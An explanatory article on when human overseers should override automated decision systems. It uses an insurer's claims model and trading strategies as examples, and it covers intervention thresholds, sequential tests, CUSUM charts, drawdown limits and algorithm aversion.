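# Human override of automated decision systems: stepping in too soon, failing to step in, and designing for both

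## The two ways a human overseer can fail

Human override means that a person replaces or blocks a decision that an automated system has made or would make. For example, someone may have the power to overrule software that scores a bank's loan applicants, places a fund's orders or marks suspicious patches on a hospital's scans. The whole automated chain, from data to model to decision to action, is a pipeline. Its overseer is the person with authority to approve, change or stop what the pipeline does. The system doesn't have to use artificial intelligence. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), also counts systems that run on fixed rules.

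European law relies heavily on human overseers. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". But a person's presence alone does not improve a system's results. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervention, and judges it by whether it makes harm rarer or milder. By that standard, an overseer can fail either by not intervening when the system causes harm or by intervening wrongly and causing harm.

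### Approving decisions and interrupting them

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify an overseer's position by what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision can take effect without the person, the person is a gate, or "in the loop". If the pipeline produces decisions by itself and the person can block or change them, the person is a switch, or "on the loop". These can be adjacent levels on a scale of automation, where the computer acts if the human approves at one level and unless the human vetoes in time at the next. One person may hold both positions. A driver might have to confirm each lane change of an automated car but have only the option to change its route. Emergency braking happens too fast to correct in the moment, so the driver can control it only by adjusting the settings beforehand.

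When an overseer does nothing, people are left waiting if decisions need the overseer's approval, but a pipeline that runs until the overseer stops it will keep running, whether its decisions are right or wrong.

People are tempted to approve everything at a gate, and routine approval provides no oversight, according to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026). In *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, Barot (2024) describes a legal case involving SCHUFA, a German company that scores customers' creditworthiness for banks. A bank employee formally made each lending decision, but employees systematically followed the score, and in December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice treated the score itself as an automated decision. At a switch, nobody has to look at any particular decision, so the overseer needs some sign that one deserves a look. *Data Governance for Generative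 and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this sign has to distinguish a bad action from a merely unusual one.

### Four outcomes and two errors

An insurer might use a model to approve or refuse claims. The model gets 5% of claims wrong when it is sound and 10% when it is broken, for example because repair prices have changed since it was trained. The overseer can leave it running or stop it and send the claims to a fallback, here claims handlers who work by hand. The overseer cannot see directly whether the model is sound. Audits and appeals turn up mistakes, but a sound model makes mistakes too.

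| | Model is sound | Model is broken |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer intervenes** | Premature override | Warranted intervention |
| **Overseer does not intervene** | Warranted restraint | Freeze |

A premature override usually follows a run of bad results. An overseer may fail to step in because a rule forbids it, because the process is slow, or because they trust the machine. Barot describes two rigid attitudes that produce these errors, rejecting a system's suggestions on principle (algorithm aversion) and accepting them blindly (automation bias).

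The same grid applies to a single decision, where the two errors can easily occur together. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI system that was right three times in four. In every 100 judgements, participants overrode the advice about 30 times, roughly 21 times when it was correct and 10 when it was wrong. They also accepted wrong advice about 15 times. Telling participants to trust the system more, or to trust it less, would have addressed only one of these errors.

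A broken model and a wrong decision still call for different responses. The insurer's broken model gets 90% of claims right, so an overseer who reversed its decisions at random would get nine claims wrong for every one they corrected. To reverse a decision, the overseer needs a reason specific to that claim. Evidence that the model is broken is a reason to replace it, provided the fallback does better.

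### Dekker's double bind

People who work from written procedures faced this pair of errors long before anyone supervised a machine-learning model. *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) describes their position as a double bind. An accident may result if they keep to the procedure when the situation calls for something else, or if they depart from it without full knowledge of the circumstances. Others will blame them for inflexibility in the first case and for the departure in the second.

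Dekker's main example is the 1998 crash of a Swissair airliner near Halifax, Nova Scotia. The crew noticed a burning smell and then smoke in the cockpit. The co-pilot wanted to descend fast and dump fuel early so that the aircraft would be light enough to land. The captain told him not to descend too quickly, insisted on working through the checklists for smoke and fire, and put off the decision about fuel. The fire spread, the aircraft became uncontrollable, and all 229 people on board died. The co-pilot's plan might not have saved them. The crew were in a bind because they did not know how badly the fire had damaged the aircraft, or whether they could attempt a landing without dumping fuel. The Mann Gulch forest fire of 1949 is a starker case, because the firefighters who died were the ones who obeyed the standing order to carry their tools everywhere.

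A pipeline is in effect a procedure that runs itself, so Dekker's analysis applies with one adjustment. Failing to adapt corresponds to a freeze, in which the overseer doesn't step in when needed. A failed adaptation is a broader category than a premature override because it also includes necessary interventions done badly, such as handing claims from a broken model to people who decide them even worse.

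After an accident, organisations tend to demand stricter compliance. When American fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, headquarters in Europe responded with several inches of paper rules. Dekker argues that such pressure does not resolve the dilemma of whether to follow a procedure or adapt it, and may make it worse. People under threat of punishment want more evidence before they depart from a procedure, and they may not have time to gather it. They therefore make fewer needless departures but fail to adapt more often. Giving people latitude without the skill to use it has the opposite effect. Dekker holds that only better judgement about when and how to adapt reduces both errors, but concedes that how to teach such judgement remains an open question.

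### Discrimination and readiness to intervene

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, gives this argument a precise form. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. It separates discrimination, meaning how well an overseer tells a broken model from a sound one, from the overseer's general readiness to step in. Let H be the share of broken models on which the overseer steps in, and FA the share of sound models on which the overseer also steps in. With z standing for the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, the formulas in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) are:

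d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a higher c means that the overseer wants more evidence before acting. A few invented overseers show how each quantity affects the errors.

| Overseer | Broken models left running | Sound models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| d′ = 1, c = 0 | 31% | 31% |
| d′ = 1, c = 0.5 (more reluctant) | 50% | 16% |
| d′ = 2, c = 0 (better discrimination) | 16% | 16% |

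Pressure to comply moves an overseer from the top row to the middle row. Premature overrides fall by half, and freezes rise from 31% to 50%.

The used-car experiment contains a shift of nearly this kind. Some participants saw only the system's overall verdict. Others saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, with an explanation for each. The more detailed display raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 67.8% to 77.4%, but lowered the rate at which they overrode wrong advice from 43.8% to 35.4%. By the formulas above, people became only slightly better at telling wrong advice from correct advice (d′ rose from 0.31 to 0.38) but much more reluctant to override (c rose from 0.31 to 0.56).

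Still, their accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, because the advice was usually right and they had been overriding it too often. So although pressure only trades one error for the other, the trade can be worth making. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found room to reduce both errors in ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on matters from skin cancer to faked videos. When the AI contradicted a person's own judgement, the person adopted its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% of cases where it was wrong. People were poor at telling right advice from wrong, and generally reluctant to take advice that was on average better than their own judgement. Both studies concern single recommendations, however, and nobody in them had to decide from a record of results whether a whole model had become unreliable, which may well be harder.

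### The intervention threshold

How ready an overseer ought to be depends on what the two errors cost. Suppose that intervening on a sound model costs F and that leaving a broken one running costs M, and let p be the probability, on the evidence so far, that the model is broken. Stepping in is a mistake only if the model is sound, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Waiting is a mistake only if the model is broken, so its expected cost is pM. The overseer should step in when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

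p > F / (F + M).

The threshold is 20% when F = 1 and M = 4, and 33% when F = 1 and M = 2. An overseer who insists on being fairly sure the model is broken therefore waits too long whenever a freeze does much more harm than a premature override.

The rule comes from medicine. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) credits it to Pauker and Kassirer, whose model is for doctors who must decide whether to treat a patient when the diagnosis is uncertain and there is no further test to order. The medical threshold is 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. Replacing B with M and H with F makes the two formulas the same.

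In the medical version, B and H each compare treating with not treating the same kind of patient. F and M likewise compare stopping a model with leaving it running, so M includes only the damage from a broken model that intervening would prevent. Suppose the insurer's claims handlers get 6% of claims wrong, every wrong decision does the same harm, and switching over is free. Stopping a sound model then adds one wrong decision per hundred claims (6 instead of 5), and leaving a broken one running adds four (10 instead of 6). These are the F = 1 and M = 4 of the first example. The less accurate the handlers are, the more reason there is to hesitate before stopping the model. If they get 7.5% of claims wrong, the threshold rises to 50%, and if they get 10% wrong, there is no point in stopping even a broken model.

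Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against using the formula when the definition of the disease already includes the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent, because the outcome then counts twice. An overseer makes a similar mistake if they call a model broken because it has lost money and then include the same losses in M.

The threshold also depends on whose losses the overseer counts. The EDPS observes that operators may leave an output alone because they fear what will happen to them if they override it and the system later proves right. If that fear raises F from 1 to 4 in the overseer's own estimate, the threshold rises from 20% to 50%, although nothing has changed for the insurer or its customers.

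Doctors can often also order a test. For that situation, Pauker and Kassirer derived two other thresholds in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). The doctor treats above the upper threshold, does not treat below the lower one, and tests in between. The insurer's overseer can do much the same by auditing another batch of claims, if the delay does little enough harm.

### Why a good outcome does not prove the intervention right

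Suppose that a needless intervention causes a loss of F = 1, a failure to intervene when the model is wrong causes a loss of M = 4, and the overseer steps in when the probability p that the model is wrong is 25%. The model will turn out to be right three times in four, and the intervention will then look like a mistake. Stepping in was still the right decision, because its expected loss was 0.75, compared with 1 for waiting.

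The reverse error, stepping in too soon, is harder to notice. Suppose a sound model gets 5% of claims wrong on average, but an audit of 100 claims finds ten mistakes by bad luck. The overseer stops the model and brings in human handlers, who get 6% wrong. The next audit finds six mistakes, so the intervention seems to have helped, although the model would have made five on average. Nobody can observe how the model would have done unless someone keeps it running in the background without acting on its decisions.

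Accident investigators can make a related mistake. A study for an aircraft manufacturer named pilots' deviation from basic procedure as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. Dekker objects that deviations may be proportionally just as common on flights that end safely, so accidents alone cannot show that deviating causes them. A record of interventions that ended well has the same defect if it omits the occasions when the overseer held back. Success can also make an organisation less cautious, because a departure from the rules that ends safely tends to become the new normal, against which people judge the next departure.

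## Telling a bad run from a broken model

To use the intervention threshold, an overseer has to estimate p, the probability that the model is broken. Results are noisy evidence because either a sound or a broken model can have a good or bad run by chance. In an audit of 20 claims, the insurer's model will average one mistake if it is sound (a 5% error rate) and two if it is broken (10%), and random variation can easily obscure a difference that small.

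Suppose the audit finds three mistakes in 20 claims. A sound model does this badly or worse about 7.5% of the time, but the chance that this model is sound is much higher than 7.5%, because broken models are rare. If 10 of 100 such models are broken, about seven of the 90 sound ones and three of the broken ones will make three or more mistakes, so most of the models with a bad audit are sound.

The overseer should instead compare how probable the result is under each explanation. Exactly three mistakes have a probability of 19.0% if the model is broken and 6.0% if it is sound, so the result favours "broken" by about 3.2 to 1. This figure is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule says how to use it:

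odds of "broken" after the audit = odds before the audit × likelihood ratio.

If one model in ten is broken before the audit, the odds that a given model is broken are 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 3.2 gives about 0.35 to 1, or a probability of 26%.

| Mistakes in 20 claims | Chance if sound | Chance if broken | Likelihood ratio | Probability broken, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8% | 12.2% | 0.34 | 4% |
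| 1 | 37.7% | 27.0% | 0.72 | 7% |
| 2 | 18.9% | 28.5% | 1.5 | 14% |
| 3 | 6.0% | 19.0% | 3.2 | 26% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 9.0% | 6.7 | 43% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 3.2% | 14 | 61% |

An overseer with a threshold of 20% should stop the model after three mistakes, and one with a threshold of 33% should leave it running. Both are reading the audit correctly, and their thresholds differ only because a freeze would do more harm in the second overseer's case.

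The starting probability, or prior, matters just as much. Three mistakes raise a prior of 5% to only 14%, which is below both thresholds, but they raise a prior of 20% to 44%, which is above both. The best guide to the prior is how often similar models have broken. An overseer who raises the prior because the latest audit looked bad, and then applies the likelihood ratio from that audit, counts the three mistakes twice.

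### Wald's sequential test

Twenty claims will often be too few to tell whether the model is broken, so the overseer needs a rule for when to stop collecting evidence. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) sets out the standard rule, the sequential probability ratio test. The overseer updates the likelihood ratio after every case and stops as soon as it crosses an upper or lower threshold.

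Logarithms make the arithmetic easier because the overseer can add instead of multiply. Each mistake adds ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.69 to a running total, and each correct decision adds ln(0.90/0.95) = −0.054, so one mistake cancels about 13 correct decisions. For a 5% chance of error each way, the overseer decides that the model is broken when the total reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, and that it is sound when the total reaches −2.94. *Severe head injury in children*, a study of deaths in intensive care units in England and Wales, used the same limits, along with stricter ones of ±4.6 for a 1% chance of error.

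Three mistakes in 20 claims bring the total to 1.16, so the test continues. Five mistakes in the first five claims would end it, and so would 55 correct decisions in a row from the start.

The average length of the test depends on how fast the total moves. On average, the total rises by 0.10 × 0.693 − 0.90 × 0.054 = 0.0207 per claim if the model is broken and falls by 0.0167 if it is sound. The test ends at the correct limit 95% of the time and at the wrong one 5% of the time, so by the end the total has moved an average of 0.9 × 2.94 = 2.65 in the right direction. Dividing 2.65 by each rate gives an average length of about 130 claims for a broken model and 160 for a sound one.

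An overseer who fixed the size of the audit in advance would need about 290 claims for the same error rates. This saving agrees with a general result in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (Doerks, Ekström and Wang, 2026), which studied an idealised version of the problem where evidence arrives continuously. In that version, Wald's test needs 51% fewer observations on average when both error rates are 5%. When the two error rates are equal, the saving is always between 36% and 75%, and it grows as the overseer demands more certainty.

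These are averages, and the test can run much longer when neither hypothesis is true. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives the example of testing whether a coin is fair or lands heads 60% of the time. The test takes about 138 tosses on average if the coin is fair and 139 if it lands heads 60% of the time, but 235 if the true figure is 55%. Similarly, if the model gets 7.5% of claims wrong, the insurer's overseer would wait for about 220 claims, and the test could then favor either hypothesis.

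Waiting also gives a broken model time to make more mistakes. If auditors check one claim in ten, the pipeline decides 1,300 claims while they check 130. At four avoidable mistakes per hundred claims, that is about 52 avoidable mistakes.

Error rates of 5% are therefore too strict for many overseers. With a prior of 10%, a total of 2.94 means a 68% probability that the model is broken, far above either threshold. An overseer who must decide at once should step in when the likelihood ratio reaches 2.25 (for a threshold of 20%) or 4.5 (for 33%). One who can audit more claims cheaply should wait for a somewhat higher ratio. Overseers should base the limits on these costs rather than on the custom of using 5%.

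### CUSUM charts for a change midway

Wald's test assumes that the model has been either sound or broken all along. More often, a model works well for a while and then breaks, and a simple running total is slow to reflect that. After 500 claims from a sound model, the total would be about −8.4. If the model then broke, the total would take roughly another 550 claims to reach 2.94, because the claims from before the break would still count in the model's favour.

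The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, removes this credit by never letting the total fall below zero:

G(n) = max(0, G(n−1) + w(n)),

where w(n) is 0.69 for a mistake and −0.05 for a correct decision, as before. The overseer investigates when G passes a limit h. There is no lower limit, so the chart never clears the model for good. It just keeps running.

A higher limit means fewer false alarms but slower detection. With h = 2.94, the insurer's chart raises a false alarm roughly once in 1,000 audited claims and takes about 100 claims to detect a break. With h = 4, it raises one only every 3,000 to 4,000 claims and takes about 150 to detect a break, which is worthwhile if false alarms are expensive. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that, for a given rate of false alarms, a CUSUM has the shortest delay of any chart in detecting the change it is tuned to detect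 (Bourazas, 2026, *Statistical Process Control*).

The chart also gives an estimate of when the trouble began, which is just after G was last at zero. If that was the week of a software update, the overseer can check the update first.

Both methods assume that mistakes occur independently. A hailstorm can break this assumption by sending the insurer dozens of similar claims that the model gets wrong for the same reason. Bourazas gives the example of a chart that should raise a false alarm every 200 observations on average, but raises one every 38 when each observation has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before. The usual remedy is to predict each observation from the previous ones and chart the difference between the observed and predicted values.

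Some cases are also harder than others, and a run of hard ones can look like a decline. Surgeons face this problem because their patients differ in risk. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, built charts for 45 surgeons in Lyon that compare each outcome with the risk predicted for that patient. The insurer could do the same by predicting the probability q that the model will get each claim wrong. To detect a doubling of the odds of a mistake, it would add ln(2/(1 + q)) to the total for each mistake and subtract ln(1 + q) for each correct decision. A correct decision then subtracts only 0.02 on an easy claim (q = 2%) but 0.18 on a hard one (q = 20%).

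Risk-adjusted tests have produced results close to those of formal inspection. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* applied Wald's method to 23,020 heart bypass admissions in Massachusetts and raised six alerts for high mortality at three hospitals. The state's public reports had identified five, at two hospitals. The state's list is also a statistical judgement, so the agreement between the two methods does not prove that either was right about a given hospital.

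### Why trading results take years to settle the question

Trading strategies are a harder case because luck dominates their results for a long time. The usual measure of a strategy's quality is its Sharpe ratio, which is its average yearly return above the risk-free rate divided by the yearly volatility of its returns. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 and volatility of 10% beats the risk-free rate by 10 percentage points a year on average, but falls short of it in about one year in six.

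Wald's test takes an average of about 5.3/S² years to tell a Sharpe ratio of S from zero with error rates of 5%, calculated from the formulas in Doerks and colleagues. That is 16 months for a Sharpe ratio of 2, a little over five years for a ratio of 1, and 21 years for a ratio of 0.5. A test of fixed length would need 43 years for a ratio of 0.5.

A CUSUM chart can detect a loss of skill much faster if its user tolerates more false alarms. In *Using Statistical Process Control to Monitor Active Managers*, Philips, Yashchin and Stein (2003) cite the common claim that it takes 40 years to determine whether a fund manager beats the benchmark, and show that a CUSUM can take just 40 months to detect a manager who merely matches it. If a manager's information ratio (a Sharpe ratio measured against a benchmark) falls from 0.5 to zero, a chart that detects the fall in 40 months on average will also,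 by the standard approximation, raise a false alarm about every seven years on a manager whose ratio stays at 0.5.

Alarms on fund managers have been poor predictors. Morgan Stanley Investment Management's *When Good Managers Stumble* (2025) applied a CUSUM to managers with above-median records, using data from 1993 to 2020. Only 52.8% of those who set off the alarm failed to improve over the next three years. The study then compared each manager with funds of similar style. Managers who had beaten those funds while the whole style was doing badly, and whose style had done well in the long run, recovered 62.1% of the time. These comparisons raised the share of correct calls to 59.5%. The firm was testing its own method, and some of the recoveries must have been luck. Comparing a model with similar ones is still a sensible step for any overseer, because a slump that hits all of them is weaker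 evidence against any one of them.

### How deep and how long a normal drawdown can be

Investors tend to judge a strategy by its drawdown, the fall in its cumulative profit from the latest peak. Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2017), in *You are in a drawdown. When should you start worrying?*, worked out how bad a drawdown can be when nothing is wrong. They model cumulative profit as a steady drift plus random noise:

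dPnL = μ dt + σ dW,

where PnL is the cumulative profit and loss, μ the average yearly profit, σ the yearly volatility and dW the random part. They measure profit in units of yearly volatility, so that σ = 1 and the Sharpe ratio is simply μ. Then they ask about the drawdown in progress on a fixed date, such as the end of a ten-year record. Its length is the time since the peak, and its depth is the distance below the peak.

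For a ten-year record, the limits that a sound strategy exceeds only 5% of the time are approximately:

length = 2.14/SR² years

depth = 1.5/SR yearly volatilities.

The depth limit is d = 1.5/SR, measured in multiples of annual volatility, because over a long record the chance that the current drawdown is deeper than d is about e^(−2·SR·d), which equals 5% at that depth. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 and volatility of 10% can be 15% below its peak, or go more than two years without a new peak, before it reaches either limit.

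Weaker strategies call for far more patience, because halving the Sharpe ratio doubles the depth limit and quadruples the length limit. Rej and colleagues find that a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 has a 5% chance of ending a ten-year record in a drawdown that has lasted at least seven years. The formula gives 8.6 years, but it overstates the limit when the drawdown takes up most of the record. They believe that both managers and investors underestimate how long and deep a normal drawdown can be.

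Recovery is also slow: Bailey and López de Prado's *Stop-outs under serial correlation and the triple penance rule* shows that, under standard assumptions, it takes three times as long as the fall. Take a strategy with Sharpe ratio SR that is so unlucky that only 5% of such strategies would do worse at any given date. After t years its cumulative profit is SR·t − 1.645√t, again in units of yearly volatility. This reaches its lowest point at t = 0.68/SR² and returns to zero at t = 2.7/SR², four times as late. With a Sharpe ratio of 1, the strategy falls for eight months and needs another two years to recover. A manager who allows only as long for the recovery as for the fall will give up on the strategy too soon.

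A drawdown can exceed the 5% limit because the strategy was unlucky, because its true Sharpe ratio is lower than its manager thought, or because the model of steady drift and simple noise is wrong. Rej and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot distinguish the first two causes. They suggest lowering the estimated Sharpe ratio until the observed drawdown is at the 5% limit. This rule is cautious, but it treats an unlucky strategy the same as one that has decayed.

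### Landolfi's decision table

*Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion* (Landolfi, 2026) turns this model into a table for monitoring a live strategy. Landolfi simulated thousands of histories for each Sharpe ratio and recorded the worst drawdown since the start, rather than the drawdown on one date. The table gives the median worst drawdown and a "worry line" that one sound strategy in ten exceeds. The selection below gives drawdown depth as a multiple of yearly volatility.

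| Sharpe ratio | Worst drawdown after 1 year: median, worry line | After 3 years | After 5 years | Longest time between peaks over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90, 1.57 | 1.45, 2.45 | 1.78, 2.96 | 1.9 years, 3.9 years |
| 1 | 0.77, 1.32 | 1.16, 1.89 | 1.37, 2.16 | 1.2 years, 2.4 years |
| 2 | 0.60, 0.97 | 0.84, 1.26 | 0.96, 1.40 | 0.6 years, 1.1 years |

The full table also gives the deepest loss below the starting level and the last date on which the strategy was below that level. At a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, at least one strategy in ten is still down overall after three years.

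Landolfi works through a rule for a strategy with an expected Sharpe ratio of 2 that has run for two years. In the table, a drawdown becomes worrying at 1.15 times yearly volatility, although the worked example gives about 1.05. If the drawdown is deeper, the manager either accepts it as bad luck that had a one-in-ten chance of happening or lowers the assumed Sharpe ratio. The case for halting the strategy is stronger if the recovery time is also unusually long.

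Like the 7.5% in the claims example, the one-in-ten line is based only on sound strategies. To estimate p, the manager also needs to know how often a broken strategy would cross it. Suppose "broken" means a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 throughout the two years. The median worst drawdown is then 1.23, so more than half of broken strategies cross the line at 1.15. A broken strategy is therefore more than five times as likely to cross it as a sound one, so a crossing raises a 10% prior probability that the strategy is broken to at least 36%. That is enough to act on if a freeze costs at least twice as much as a premature override, but there is still a good chance that the strategy is sound.

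### Fat tails, volatility clustering and uncertain Sharpe ratios

Real returns have more extreme days than the simple model assumes (fat tails), and their turbulent days tend to follow one another (volatility clustering). Landolfi simulated three years of returns with these features for several styles of strategy, all with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 and the same volatility. The figures below are worry lines relative to the simple model's.

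| | Worst drawdown | Deepest loss below start | Longest time between peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-volatility or mean-reversion | 1.32× | 1.29× | 0.86× |
| Trend-following | 1.05× | 1.02× | 1.08× |
| Market-neutral | 1.07× | 1.06× | 1.02× |
| Simple model, uncertain Sharpe ratio | 1.23× | 1.48× | 1.30× |

Short-volatility strategies, which earn small steady gains and occasionally suffer a severe loss, fall further than the simple model predicts but then recover faster. A manager who used the simple model's table would stop sound strategies too often, especially those with higher Sharpe ratios. At a Sharpe ratio of 2, the worst drawdown becomes worrying at 2.21 times yearly volatility for this style, compared with 1.28 times in the simple model. Each simulated style combines fat tails, clustering and lopsided returns, so the simulations cannot show how much each contributes.

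Uncertainty about the Sharpe ratio often matters more than any of this. A Sharpe ratio (SR) estimated from T years of returns has a standard error of about √((1 + SR²/2)/T). An estimate of 1 from three years of data has a standard error of 0.71, so the true value could easily be 0.3 or 1.7. When Landolfi drew the true ratio at random from this range, the threshold at which the deepest loss becomes worrying rose by almost half.

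The limit loosened partly because some of the simulated strategies had never been any good, so the change doesn't by itself justify tolerating almost half as much loss again. If the Sharpe ratio is estimated at 0.5 from three years of data, there is about a one in five chance that the true ratio is negative. A deep drawdown is then less surprising, partly because the strategy may be worthless. A manager with a short record should start from a higher prior that the strategy is bad, and not simply use a more lenient limit.

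Serial correlation can undermine the limits. Bailey and López de Prado find that ignoring it can lead hedge funds to underestimate potential losses by as much as 70%. They estimate that some funds dismiss more than three times as many skilled managers as they intend to. Landolfi examined an extreme case, where the correlation between returns fades slowly, and found that the threshold for worrying about the worst drawdown was up to eight times as high. Nearly all of the increase came from incorrectly converting daily volatility into multi-year volatility.

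For a real strategy, Landolfi suggests cutting past returns into blocks, joining randomly drawn blocks into artificial histories, and using these to set the drawdown limits. The blocks preserve the clustering and correlation in the data. But they cannot contain a kind of loss that the strategy has not yet had, which is a serious gap for a short-volatility strategy with no large losses on record.

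### Repeated checks and many models

If a sound model has a 5% chance of exceeding a limit on a given date, checking it every day will produce many more false alarms than checking it once. In the model of Rej and colleagues, a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 is beyond its depth limit of 1.5 about 5% of the time, but has about a 70% chance of crossing that limit at some point in ten years. A manager who watches continuously and stops each strategy at its first crossing will stop most sound strategies within a decade.

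The insurer has the same problem. If it audits 20 claims every month and stops the model whenever it finds three or more mistakes, it has a 61% chance of stopping a sound model within a year. Each audit is another chance for a false alarm, and the rule doesn't take earlier months' results into account.

Landolfi's worry lines cover the worst drawdown since the start, so a manager can look every day within one period without raising the chance of a false alarm. But reading a new line after one, two, three and five years gives a sound strategy several chances to fail, and so does watching four measures at once.

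*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes methods that remain valid however often someone checks the data. The likelihood ratio in Wald's test has this property. If the insurer's model is sound, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 to 1 against it is at most one in 20, even if the overseer checks after every claim indefinitely. Tests with this property have somewhat less power than the best test for a sample size fixed in advance. A CUSUM lacks the guarantee because it resets to zero, and it will eventually raise a false alarm on any model. Its user has to choose a tolerable interval between false alarms instead.

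Watching many models produces more false alarms in the same way. Suppose a firm runs 20 independent strategies, all sound, and investigates any whose results are bad enough that a sound strategy would have only a one-in-ten chance of producing them. The chance that it investigates none is 0.9^20, or 12%, so it will investigate at least one 88% of the time. On average it will investigate two. The worst of the 20 will usually look bad, so a manager who examines only that one is selecting for bad luck.

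To bring the chance of any false alarm back to 10%, the firm would need a line that each sound strategy has only about a 1 in 190 chance of crossing. Such a strict line would miss many broken strategies. Accepting two false alarms to catch more of them may be reasonable if an alarm only triggers a closer look, but perhaps not if it stops the strategy automatically. Strategies that hold similar positions also tend to trigger alarms together, so five simultaneous alarms may reflect a single piece of bad luck.

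### Evidence from inputs and code

Finding a fault in the data or the code can show that a model is broken much sooner than its results can. Suppose a software update leaves the repair estimate blank on incoming claims, and the insurer's model reads a blank as zero. If the field is normally blank on one claim in 100, the chance of three blanks in a row from unrelated customers is one in a million when nothing is wrong. By comparison, three wrong decisions in 20 claims favoured "broken" by only 3.2 to 1.

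Even a sound model gets some claims wrong, so its results always reflect luck as well as any faults. Many checks on inputs and code involve almost no luck, because a sound pipeline has no need to feed the model false data. The overseer can compare a sample of fields with the original documents, or rerun old claims through the pipeline to see whether it reproduces its earlier decisions. If the software is meant to give the same answer each time, one discrepancy shows that something has changed. A fund can likewise compare the orders it sent yesterday with the orders its strategy's rules require. This takes a day, whereas it may take five years of returns to tell that a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 has stopped working.

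Once the overseer confirms a serious fault, p is close to one, and it no longer matters whether the threshold is 20% or 33%. So it makes sense to check inputs and code at the first sign of bad results, before collecting many more.

Clean inputs do not prove that the model is sound, however. If repair prices have risen since the insurer trained its model, the decisions may be wrong even if every field is correct. The insurer can detect this only from results or from outside knowledge about prices.

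A model can still work well when its inputs are unusual. A hailstorm, for example, changes the mix of insurance claims without necessarily making a model worse at deciding them. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) counts a change in the data as harmful only if it degrades the model's performance too far. Similarly, *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) proposes a monitor that examines a moving window of recent inputs and raises an alarm only if the current decision has become worse than the best available one by more than a set tolerance. An overseer who treated every shift in the inputs as a fault would override models that still work.

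### When outcomes arrive late

Customers may take months to appeal against a refused claim, and borrowers may take years to default. Recent decisions look better than they are because most of the mistakes have not yet been discovered. If half of the insurer's mistakes are discovered within three months, a broken model that gets 10% of claims wrong will have known mistakes in only 5% of claims at that point, which is the full error rate of a sound model. An overseer who counts every claim without an appeal as correct will conclude that nothing is wrong.

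The simplest remedy is to judge every case after the same interval. Cordier and colleagues count complications within 30 days of surgery, so each operation has a final result a month later. The insurer could compare claims at three months with the rates expected by then, 2.5% for a sound model and 5% for a broken one. But early results contain less information, so Wald's test would need about 270 claims on average to identify a broken model, twice as many as with complete results. Whether this is quicker than waiting for complete results depends on how many claims the insurer handles.

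Other methods take into account how long each case has run. A loan that the borrower has repaid on schedule for two years is better evidence than one granted last week, though either may still default. *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine* lists several charts of this type from medicine. Stefan Steiner and Mark Jones devised one that continuously updates an estimate of patients' survival times, and Pinaki Biswas and John Kalbfleisch adapted the CUSUM to times until failure and tried it on data from transplant centres.

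An overseer can also get some outcomes early by paying for extra reviews. Claims handlers could decide a random sample of new claims by hand without seeing the model's answer, and a senior colleague could settle the disagreements. The sample has to be random because appeals come mainly from customers whose claims the model refused, so reviewing only appealed claims would reveal little about those it wrongly paid.

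Finally, some monitors try to work without outcomes. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes an alarm for models that keep adjusting themselves after deployment. The alarm uses unlabelled data to estimate whether the error rate has passed a tolerable level. Its designers limited the rate of false alarms so that nobody takes a working model offline. They then had to work on making it sensitive enough, since an alarm that never goes off also meets that limit. The insurer can use such an alarm to decide where to send its auditors while the appeals are still coming in.

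## Why people abandon a model after it errs

An overseer who sees a model make mistakes should ask how much more likely those mistakes would be if the model were broken than if it were working. Many people instead lose confidence in it and turn to a person who does worse. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this tendency in *Algorithm Aversion* and ran five experiments on it. They expected it to be harmful because statistical forecasts are usually more accurate than human ones. In an earlier review they cite, of 136 studies of health and behaviour, the average advantage was 10%.

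### Betting on a model or a person

In the first experiment, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as business school admissions officers. They used real application data, such as test scores and interview ratings, to predict how past students had ranked in their class. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data.

The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice predictions and saw the true results, one saw the model's predictions and the results, one did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students, at $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

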